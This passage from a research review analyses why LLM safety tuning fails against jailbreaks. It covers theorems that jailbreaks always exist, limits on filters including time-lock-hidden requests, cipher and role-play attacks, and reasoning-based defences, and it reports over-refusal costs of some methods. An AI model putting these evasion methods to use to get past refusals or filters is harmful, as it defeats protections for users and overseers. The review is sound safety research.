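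Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient from positions after $t_c$ is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, both for imitation and for direct preference optimisation. They then show by induction that this bound holds over a fixed number of training steps. The proof requires a learning rate small enough to keep the total change at late positions small, so it applies to fairly gentle tuning. It does not cover reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, which Young analyses.

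Direct preference optimisation does not fit easily with Qi and colleagues' informal explanation. The rejected half of each pair in its data is a complete harmful answer, so the model does train on text with a harmful opening. According to Lyu and colleagues, it learns little from that text because the base model predicts the later harmful tokens confidently.

Another reason is the form of the loss, which weights the gradient from each pair. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the two answers. Suppose tuning raises the probability of the refusal opening from 0.5 to 0.999, lowers that of the compliant opening from 0.5 to 0.001, and changes nothing else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight falls to about 0.03. The change in the opening alone can therefore remove most of the learning signal before the later tokens have changed.

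Lyu and colleagues found that the probability of the actual next token in two Llama base models levelled off well short of certainty, which supports a weaker assumption than the theorem uses. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well. They call the near-certain version idealised and present their data as evidence for a "soft" counterpart. This difference matters because at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ their bound on how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits is no tighter than the one that holds for any distribution. A token with a probability of 0.5 still has a derivative of −0.5, and a typical refusal has many more late tokens than early ones.

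Late tokens could still teach the model little if the base model already continues refusals as the data do, whether or not it is confident. Averaged over many examples with the same preceding text, the derivative for each logit is the model's probability for that token minus the token's frequency in the data. If half of the refusals continue with "help" and half with "assist", and the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5, the signals cancel even though the model is certain of neither word. Qi and colleagues found that base models usually keep refusing when given the opening of a refusal, which suggests a rough match, but Lyu and colleagues did not measure how close it is.

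Even a strong signal late in a refusal would mostly teach a model how to word refusals. To learn to stop partway through a harmful answer, the model needs training examples that contain harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose training on refusals that begin at many different positions in harmful text, still using the imitation loss.

### Distance from the start of the answer

Bach and colleagues attribute the concentration to token position. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because their chains of dependency are shorter, while the signal for later tokens is diluted as it passes through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so many terms of the loss contribute to their gradients, whereas a late token mainly affects its own term.

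This is the least convincing of the explanations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each position can draw directly on every earlier one, and all positions pass through the same number of layers. The path from the loss back to the parameters therefore does not grow with each token as it does in older recurrent networks. The second argument is correct that internal states at early positions receive extra learning signal, but that signal comes from the losses on later tokens. It helps the model predict those tokens, so it is hardly evidence that later positions go untrained.

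Pretraining also counts against the idea that position alone weakens the learning signal. It uses the same sum of losses over positions, yet Lyu and colleagues found that models learn to predict late tokens very well.

Bach and colleagues define a gradient magnitude for each position but report no measurements of it. Qi and colleagues measured gradients during harmful fine-tuning and found that they were largest at the earliest positions. The losses were also largest there, so the result cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of loss. These measurements were also taken while safety tuning was being removed, and the gradients during the original tuning could look different.

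### Separating the explanations by experiment

When the decision to refuse comes later in the answer, the explanations predict the largest change in different places. If position is the cause, it should stay at the first tokens. If expected harm is the cause, it should move to the decision. If the cause is the low probability the base model assigns to the training tokens, the change should appear wherever the training answers depart from what the base model would have written.

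Ma and colleagues ran part of this experiment on their models that assess a request before deciding on it. The divergence produced by training peaked near the decision, which is evidence against position being the main cause. This result does not show whether harm or surprise is the cause, because the decision is both consequential and hard to predict. One of their two reward schemes also checks little more than whether the stated decision is correct, so it directs the learning signal to the decision by design.

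A sharper test would add a word before the decision, such as an arbitrary colour, that the base model cannot predict and that has no bearing on harm. Young's analysis predicts no consistent signal at that word under a reward for low harm, while Lyu and colleagues' analysis predicts a strong one under imitation, at least until the model has learned the pattern. Researchers would have to run both kinds of training on the same requests, because the two theories concern different objectives and could both be right. They would also need to record gradients during training, since comparing finished models shows only the total change.

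Young suggests measuring the probability of a recovery token at each position of a harmful answer, alongside the KL divergence. Because all positions share parameters, changes meant for the opening can also affect later positions. Young predicts that the model will differ from the base model at late positions but will be no more likely to produce a recovery token there. The supporting proof shows only that such changes are uncorrelated with harm, which follows automatically once the answer's harm is determined. The prediction about recovery is therefore a separate conjecture.

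Existing evidence points somewhat against this. Bach and colleagues' decoding penalty worked, which suggests that the differences after the opening do favour safety. Repeating that test with supplied openings of a hundred tokens or more, instead of four, would show whether the differences still favour safety deep into an answer.

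## Theorems that a jailbreak always exists

Theories about the learning signal are meant to explain why models can still give harmful answers after ordinary tuning. Other researchers have tried to prove the stronger claim that some jailbreak exists however well developers tune the model. A proof that covered every model that assigns probabilities to text would settle the dispute in favour of the probability claim.

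### A model as a mixture

An early theorem of this kind comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence for one behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then split the model's distribution over whole texts into two components:

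$$P(s) = \alpha\,P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)$$

Here $s$ is a text of one or more sentences, $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the bad component's share before any prompt. The idea is that a model behaves like a blend of the many sources in its pretraining data, some polite and some abusive. Tuning makes $\alpha$ small.

A second number, $\beta$, measures how clearly a text reveals which component it came from. (It has nothing to do with the penalty weight $\beta$ in the safety objective.) After any number of sentences from the bad component, the two components must still disagree about the next sentence by more than $\beta$ on average:

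$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_-}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_-(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big] > \beta$$

The third number, $\gamma$, is negative. The bad component's average score must be $\gamma$ or lower after every possible prompt.

Under these conditions, Wolf and colleagues prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

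sentences after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

The proof works by Bayesian reweighting. A reader who sees text that only an abusive source would write soon concludes that the source is abusive, and the model's predictions shift in the same way. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

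If the prompt consists of $k$ sentences drawn from the bad component, each sentence adds more than $\beta$ on average to the logarithm of the second fraction. At least one prompt must match or exceed this average, so it multiplies the odds by more than $e^{\beta k}$. With $\beta = 5$, that is a factor of about 148 per sentence. A short prompt can therefore outweigh even a tiny $\alpha$, and the remaining terms in the formula bring the score within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's.

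Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and that $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\beta = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = e^{-20}$, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. Making the bad component about 22,000 times rarer, with $\alpha = e^{-30}$, lengthens the guaranteed prompt by only two sentences, to 6.7.

Some common safeguards also lengthen the prompt a jailbreak needs only modestly. If the developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term $\log n / \beta$, which is 0.9 sentences for 100 answers and $\beta = 5$. A protective instruction placed before the user's text adds a length roughly proportional to its own. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the good component, so the user needs more text in total.

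Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat with two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Because nobody can extract a model's real components, they trained a copy to make bad statements and took their prompts from its output. The chat model behaved well after one sentence of prompting but badly after about three, close to the theory's estimate. They judged each response only by its first sentence, and neither behaviour involves dangerous instructions.

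### What the theorem needs

The abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a "finite probability", within the limits of the framework. Those limits exclude some models that can produce harmful text, such as one whose every sentence has a one in a thousand chance of being harmful, whatever came before. Harmful sentences are always possible, but no prompt makes them more likely. The theorem does not apply because this model has no bad component with a fixed share. A component that wrote only harmful sentences would always produce ten in a row, while the whole model does so with a probability of $10^{-30}$. The component's share can therefore be at most $10^{-30}$, and longer runs push this bound towards zero.

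No useful language model ignores its context like this, but the same calculation applies to a model that has learned to return to a refusal after producing harmful text. If it did so 99 per cent of the time after each harmful sentence, a component that never did so would also have a share of zero. Training a model to recover from harmful text could therefore mean that one of the theorem's conditions no longer holds. The framework also treats prompt and answer as one continuous text, whereas safety tuning trains only on the answer, so developers can change how a model responds to a prompt without teaching it how likely the prompt is.

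Wolf and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for the mixture. A simple classifier using the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could distinguish good statements from bad ones with an average accuracy of 95 per cent across 100 behaviours. The model evidently represents the difference, but this does not show that its output divides into two components, one of which stays bad after every prompt.

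Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee is limited. If $\gamma$ is −0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the average score falls below −0.1. When every sentence scores either −1 or +1, this means the next sentence has a more than 55 per cent chance of being bad. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, and harmful instructions usually need many sentences to be useful.

The theorem also shows only that a prompt exists, not that an attacker could find it. With a further assumption about how much the two components' probabilities vary, Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component would work as jailbreak prompts. But an attacker cannot sample from that component directly. The trained copy worked well enough as a substitute in their experiment, but making it required access to the model's parameters.

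A commenter on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* calls the result "solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking cannot be fixed, only made incrementally harder". The commenter first thought it meant that a prompt can bring the probability of any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to 1, but withdrew this claim after rereading the paper. That was right, because the model only approaches the behaviour of its bad component.

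Another participant replied that harmful inputs can exist and still be too hard to find. A password-protected system, for example, is secure if the password is hard enough to guess, even though an input that unlocks it exists. This is a sound objection to calling jailbreaks unfixable. The same participant was mistaken in arguing that the proof shows only how to make a model repeat something it has said before. The theorem covers a whole category of sentences, including ones the model has never produced.

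At the estimated values, a limit on prompt length would not protect a model, because the jailbreak prompts that the theorem guarantees are only a few sentences long. Such a limit could work in principle, as the first commenter acknowledged, but with $\beta = 5$ the formula reaches 1,000 sentences only when $\alpha$ is around $10^{-2170}$. The formula is also an upper bound, so shorter prompts may work. In the sampling experiments of Angell and colleagues, ordinary paraphrases changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

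The proof applies to any distribution that meets its conditions, whether the distribution came from next-token loss, another training objective or a handwritten table, so it doesn't show that next-token loss in particular causes jailbreaks. Pretraining matters here only because it exposes the model to consistently harmful sources, which makes the conditions more plausible. Developers who filter such sources out of the data are in effect trying to remove the bad component.

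### Whether tuning makes bad behaviour easier to trigger

Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowers $\alpha$ but raises $\beta$. Bad behaviour would become rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so each bad sentence in a prompt would shift the odds further. For example, if tuning raised $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 6 to 25 and $\beta$ from 1.5 to 7.5, the bad component's share would fall by a factor of about 180 million. Yet with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the prompt length sufficient to guarantee bad behaviour would fall from 6.5 sentences to 3.8. If true, the conjecture would support the objective claim.

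The evidence for it is thin. It comes from one pair of models, Llama 2 13B with and without chat tuning, and the same two behaviours. The estimated $\beta$ was between 1 and 2 for the base model and about five times higher for the chat model, but the prompts for the two models had different formats.

The estimation method may also produce the pattern by itself. Wolf and colleagues plotted the KL divergence between the model and the stand-in for its bad component against prompt length. They took $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the curve's starting height and $\beta$ from how steeply it falls. A tuned model's curve starts higher, so if it reaches zero after about as many sentences as the base model's, it must fall more steeply. A lower $\alpha$ then comes with a higher $\beta$.

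Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested a related idea. They studied how language models pick up a behaviour from examples in the prompt, and modelled the odds of that behaviour after $n$ examples as

$$\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}\left(\frac{q_1}{q_0}\right)^{Kn}$$

Here $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ are the starting shares of the behaviour and its alternative, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the probabilities of one example under each, and $K$ measures how efficiently the model learns from that example. The starting share corresponds to $\alpha$, and $K\log(q_1/q_0)$ corresponds to $\beta$. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning and found that tuning reduced the starting share of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples. This agrees with the first half of the conjecture but does not support the second.

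They also trained small models, with at most 114 million parameters, on artificial text from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on text from only one. Light fine-tuning sharply reduced the starting shares of the other four processes but left the models' knowledge of them largely intact. Suppressing that knowledge took more fine-tuning, and larger models needed more than smaller ones. In this toy setting, at least, extra fine-tuning changed more than the starting shares, as the data-and-effort claim predicts.

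The evidence for the Bayesian formula is mixed. Before the toy models were fine-tuned, it predicted the rest of each learning curve from the first 5 per cent better than the three alternatives the researchers tried. After fine-tuning, all three alternatives fitted slightly better than the formula. Language models may therefore behave only approximately as the reweighting argument assumes.

### Counting safe and harmful answers

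In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) use a different argument to prove a theorem they call "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For each harmful concept, the model has $n$ possible answers, of which $n_h$ are harmful. They assume that tuning changes the answers' probabilities without eliminating the harmful ones.

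Every way of dividing the probability among the answers is a point in a geometric shape called a simplex. With three possible answers, the simplex is a triangle. The points where the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least $p$ make up the harmful zone. The threshold $p$ is small, because an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can ask about $1/p$ times. The zone's share of the simplex is

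$$V = \sum_{j=0}^{n_h-1}\binom{n-1}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{n-1-j}$$

With 101 possible answers, 20 of them harmful, and $p = 0.1$, the share is about 0.998, so nearly every way of dividing the probability among the answers gives the harmful ones at least a tenth of it in total.

Su and colleagues then assume that by changing the query the attacker can move the model's point some distance towards the harmful zone. This in effect enlarges the zone to a share $V'$. In slightly simplified form, the theorem puts the chance that the attacker succeeds against a randomly drawn tuned model at no less than

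$$1 - \kappa\,(1 - V')$$

where $\kappa$ is the highest density of tuned models anywhere in the remaining safe region, relative to an even spread over the whole simplex.

The result depends almost entirely on $\kappa$. If tuned models were spread evenly, $\kappa$ would be 1, and in the example the attacker would succeed at least 99.8 per cent of the time without changing the query. But tuning is meant to concentrate models in the safe region. If it put all of them there, $\kappa$ would be at least $1/(1-V')$, the bound would be zero or negative, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Su and colleagues argue that such concentration is unrealistic because people can write only a limited number of safe answers for training, but the proof does not establish this. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can move the point, so it does not explain why rewording a request works.

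A separate theorem about pretraining shows that a model's average error on harmful prompts is at most its overall error divided by the share of harmful prompts in the data. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore also imitate the harmful part. Su and colleagues cite an estimate, which they consider far too low, that 0.2 per cent of Llama 2's pretraining documents were harmful. At that share, the bound is informative only if the overall error is below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conclusion that pretrained models imitate harmful data is still plausible, but it applies to models before safety tuning.

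Su and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence about the cause. They blame the KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model close to a reference model that may itself comply with harmful requests. Their remedy changes only the reference model's input, adding a reminder to be ethical at the start of each harmful prompt. In the earlier example with two possible answers and a penalty weight of 0.5, the optimal model complied with probability 0.12. If the reminder lowered the reference model's probability of compliance from 0.5 to 0.05, the optimal model's probability would fall to about 0.007.

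They trained two models on the same preference data, one with ordinary direct preference optimisation and the other with the changed reference. The attack success rates below are averages over plain requests and ten kinds of attack. HarmBench is another standard set of harmful requests. The AdvBench column covers only the first 100 AdvBench requests.

| Training | HarmBench success rate (%) | AdvBench success rate (%) | General answer quality (out of 10) |
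|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.5 | 40.1 | 6.3 |
| Ordinary preference optimisation | 42.0 | 28.4 | 6.8 |
| Changed reference | 37.0 | 20.9 | 6.6 |

The improvement gives some support to the claim about the objective, because both methods used the same preference pairs. However, the new method also had extra information, because another language model had labelled which prompts were harmful. The wording of the reminder also mattered. With the least effective of four wordings, the rates were 41.9 and 29.0 per cent, about the same as for ordinary training. Even with the best wording, more than a third of the HarmBench attempts succeeded, so the choice of reference can explain only part of this model's weakness.

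### Limits on filters

Developers can also add filters, separate programs that check prompts or answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that filters also have limits. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles. The maker of such a puzzle can create it quickly, but anyone else must do a long series of calculations one after another to solve it, so extra processors don't help.

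Such a puzzle can hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time solves the puzzle and follows the request, while a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, some model and some source of harmful prompts exist for which every such filter fails.

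This result depends on three assumptions. First, time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. Second, the filter must have much less computing time than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this second assumption by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the same question of trust, and that developers could use such a filter instead of the model. Third, the model must decode the hidden request and carry it out, and the proof constructs a model specifically to do this.

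Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be "contrived", but reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite a theft of over 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum network in 2016. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that ordinary chat models have this weakness. Further theorems show that more powerful filters fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key of its own. Those results are relevant to a sabotaged model, but much less relevant to one whose developer is trying to make it refuse reliably.

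The theorem about output filters applies even to filters with more computing time than the model. For any model, it constructs a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Ball and colleagues have in mind harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. The construction has little relevance to most jailbreak tests, which concern instructions that a knowledgeable reader could recognise as dangerous.

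They conclude that safety cannot come from filters without access to the model's internals, but the proofs support only the narrower conclusion that no such filter works for every possible model and every definition of harm. The proofs do not depend on how developers trained the model, so they do not favour any of the three claims about the cause. They do weaken the hope that external filters could always compensate if the probability claim were true.

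*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses the theory of computation to derive a different limit. A set of texts is decidable if some program can always determine, in finite time, whether a text belongs to it. If a model can output any text, an exact filter exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable, and the same holds when the filter is itself a language model. An exact filter can therefore exist for texts that contain a banned phrase, but not for programs that would ever delete a file, because no program can predict what every other program will do.

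The paper adds that "None of this shows that guardrails are ineffective", since a filter that makes some errors can still stop most harmful answers. Real services also limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible answers is finite, and every finite set is decidable in principle. For such a service, the difficulty is agreeing on what to forbid and checking for it with reasonable resources.

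## Tests with disguised requests: competing aims and gaps in training

Soon after ChatGPT's release, ordinary users were sharing prompts on social media that got past its refusals. Theorems about the existence of jailbreaks do not explain why users found so many so quickly. They only rewrote the request, since they could not change the decoding or write the start of the answer, and the model itself produced a compliant opening.

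Shallow safety alignment explains part of this. Some automated attacks search for extra text that makes an agreeable opening more likely, and Qi and colleagues argue that these attacks work because safety tuning does little to prevent harmful output after the opening. They claim to explain only "many" of the known weaknesses. Their account explains why a model continues once it has started to comply, but not why a disguised request gets a compliant first token, even though tuning is strongest at that position.

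### Two explanations from 2023

The first influential answer came in July 2023 from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two ways in which safety tuning fails.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes some jailbreaks to competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing a very unlikely continuation. If training rewarded helpfulness or fluency more strongly than refusal in such situations, the model complies.

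The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format or a simple code even though none of its safety examples used that format or code. It then treats the request like an ordinary one, because nothing in its tuning connects that kind of input with refusal.

The researchers tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all current in spring 2023. They tried about 30 kinds of prompt, including controls, on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used or collected in their own safety testing. The models always gave their most probable answer, so successes did not depend on chance in sampling. The researchers labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

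When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the requests and Claude answered none. The most effective prompt for each model raised these rates to 94 and 84 per cent, and each model answered every request with at least one of the prompts. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best prompts worked for 96 per cent of requests on GPT-4 and 99 per cent on Claude.

The controls support both explanations. GPT-4 answered 25 per cent of the requests when instructions discouraged its usual refusal wording and none when those instructions were reversed, so their content mattered, as one would expect if aims compete. GPT-4 also answered 34 per cent of the requests when they were encoded in one way. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent of these, mostly because it could not understand them.

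These tests show that prompts designed around the two ideas work, but not how much of the vulnerability each idea explains. The researchers could not see how the companies had trained the models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Nearly two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two ideas a "prominent hypothesis" and said the causes were insufficiently understood.

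The two explanations are also hard to separate. One role-play prompt, of a type that *Jailbroken* attributes to competing objectives, succeeded on 75 per cent of the requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. If the training objective made the conflict between aims unavoidable, more training of the usual kind should not have resolved it so completely. The conflict seems to matter most where the training examples never established which aim should take priority, which makes it partly a gap in the data. However, the training also made Claude refuse even a harmless question in the same role-play format, and it did not protect Claude against the other prompts. *Jailbroken* concludes that training against known attacks is not enough.

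### Whether larger models would be safer

*Jailbroken* argues that scale alone will solve neither problem. For competing objectives, it cites InstructGPT's training objective, which includes the KL penalty and a term that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. Safety therefore has to compete with closeness to the pretrained model even during safety tuning, however large the model is. The researchers suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining. They clearly tie the vulnerability to training objectives, writing that even an "idealized execution" of existing methods would leave exploitable weaknesses.

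The conflict is real, but its strength depends on the penalty weight, which can be adjusted. As the earlier example with two possible answers showed, a small enough weight makes refusal almost certain at the optimum, provided that the reward model recognises the request as harmful. A good enough disguise may also keep the reward model from detecting the harm, and better optimisation does not help in that case. Better data might, because the fault lies in what the reward model learned.

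According to the mismatched generalisation argument, larger models learn to understand more kinds of input, so safety tuning has more to cover. GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in one simple cipher, but the researchers predicted that GPT-5 might. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter, for example, cannot flag a message that only the model can decode.

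Capability has grown as they predicted. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, gave five Claude models science questions inside 28 jailbreak prompts, most of which used some kind of code. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1 per cent of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7 per cent. Opus 4.5 could decode some messages that Haiku 4.5 could not. The experiment measured how well the models answered disguised questions, not how often they refused them. A model that can read a disguised request is also better able to recognise the harm in it, so greater capability could help either attackers or defenders.

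Larger models are not consistently safer or less safe than smaller ones. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average attack success rate (+0.11). But larger models did worse against two attacks whose prompts read as meaningful text (+0.44 and +0.50). The paper's explanation is that larger models understand these prompts better. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models (−0.64), but it compared only seven open models, so this could easily be chance. Attacks succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about half the rate for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

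Wu and colleagues compared GPT and DeepSeek models and found that the GPT models lost less robustness as they grew. They suggested that stronger safety training was the reason. All these studies support the claim that size alone does not make a model safe. But the models they compare also differ in tuning, so the studies cannot show that the usual objective would fail on a large model with much better safety data.

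### Training models to reason about the rules

One way to pursue parity is to use the model's own abilities for safety. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes jailbreaks partly to models having to answer instantly and partly to their having to infer the rules from labelled examples instead of learning them directly. Its method starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. Developers give this model the relevant safety rules with each request and collect its reasoning and answers. They then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, during reinforcement learning, a reward model that is given the rules scores the answers.

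OpenAI reported that o1, a reasoning model trained in this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models while refusing fewer harmless requests. In its main illustration, o1 decodes a request written in the same cipher that *Jailbroken* used for its prediction about GPT-5, recognises the trick and refuses. Safety kept up with capability in this example, but OpenAI chose it, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

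Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) published better measurements a month later in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic problems containing text meant to change the answer, attack success usually fell towards zero. It did not on harmful requests, where an automated attacker that could rephrase the request usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by finding a version that the rules did not clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues regard this more as a problem of unclear rules and grading than of robustness.

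Forty people also tried to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Longer reasoning made attacks harder, but a person willing to try a few dozen times would still usually succeed.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the setting and on earlier training. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust too, but makes them less robust when the reasoning steps are exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attack resembles its training data. If so, reasoning helps safety training work against more attacks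 but does not replace it, and gaps in the training data still matter.

Open replications found similar results. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six smaller models on the safety reasoning of larger ones. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The students learned the style of reasoning but still gave some unsafe answers, often to requests they usually refused. These answers were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before this training. When the researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one whose internal state was least like the original model's, attack success fell by roughly 30 per cent on average. The old behaviour had evidently survived alongside the new, much as it does after ordinary tuning.

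Shida, Imai and Kansa's *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a small test of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in which making the prompts more complex raised the attack success rate from 14.3 to 71.4 per cent. They take this as support for mismatched generalisation, but they explain it by suggesting that complex tasks displace reasoning about safety, which could happen even if the training data had covered similar prompts.

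### Harm hidden among harmless material

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, turned this idea of crowding out into a simple mathematical model. They represent a prompt as the average of one harmful concept $c_0$ and $k$ harmless ones:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\,(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k)$$

A detector $w$ responds to the harmful concept and ignores the others, so its signal for the whole prompt is

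$$w^\top x_0 = \frac{w^\top c_0}{k+1}$$

With nine harmless concepts, the signal is a tenth as strong as for the plain request. Wei and colleagues prove that, in this model, the number of reasoning steps used to judge safety must grow at least in proportion to $k$ for the model to refuse. Real language models can give the harmful part of a prompt more weight than the rest instead of averaging, so the theorem describes a possible weakness, not a necessary one.

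Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, are consistent with this explanation. The attack success rate rose from 9 per cent on the simplest of three sets of harmful prompts to 58 per cent on the most complex. In the simplest set, safety took up 55.1 per cent of the model's reasoning before refusals and 27.2 per cent before harmful answers. In the most complex set, the shares were 24.8 and 6.4 per cent. It is uncertain whether reasoning more about safety causes refusals, because a model that has already recognised a request as harmful will naturally write more about safety.

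The RAPO training method first teaches a model by imitation to begin its reasoning with a safety assessment. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward assessments that are as thorough as the prompt requires, and final answers that refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, RAPO cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 62.3 to 7.4 per cent. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered also fell, from 99.2 to 90.4 per cent.

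Tests of the separate parts on the 1.7-billion-parameter model help show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the objective. Imitation alone cut attack success from 70.9 to 36.1 per cent. The rate was 22.3 per cent when reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answers, and 15.8 per cent when it also rewarded the reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from suitable examples and a fairly ordinary reward, while the reasoning reward, the new term in the objective, added a smaller gain. But 300 of the training prompts came from the same project as the WildJailbreak test, so these figures are weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar disguises.

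An independent test of RAPO was less favourable. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, applied it to four open reasoning models and tested them on harmful and harmless requests chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Attack success before RAPO (%) | After (%) | Harmless requests refused before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 34.7 | 6.0 | 35.0 |
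| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 55.4 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Two models became much safer but refused far more harmless requests, and the other two got worse on both measures. None of the five other training methods that Ri and colleagues tried consistently improved both measures. A model that simply refuses more often will do better on any test of harmful requests, so a falling attack success rate is weak evidence that the model has learned to recognize disguised requests.

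Reasoning also changed fewer decisions than its text suggests. Ri and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning a fifth of the way through and had them write several final answers. The answers to a given request nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The models' internal state at the first reasoning token predicted the outcome fairly well. The reasoning sometimes seemed to reverse the decision on whether to refuse, but between 71 and 92 per cent of these apparent reversals had no significant effect on the final answer.

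Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome the same for 70 to 97 per cent of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Three models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, which refused more of both. According to Shida and colleagues, OpenAI trained it with deliberative alignment, so training may determine whether reasoning makes a model more or less likely to comply.

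These findings are compatible with those of Zaremba and colleagues, who measured the largest gains where the rules were clear. Hard test sets contain many requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. On these requests, longer reasoning has so far mostly changed how readily models refuse, rather than how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. However, Ri and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size, and the strongest commercial models of 2026 may use their reasoning better.

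## What the model's internal signals show

A chat model may comply with a disguised harmful request because it fails to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and comply anyway. Better detection would fix only the first problem. The answer alone does not show which problem occurred, so researchers have examined models' internal signals.

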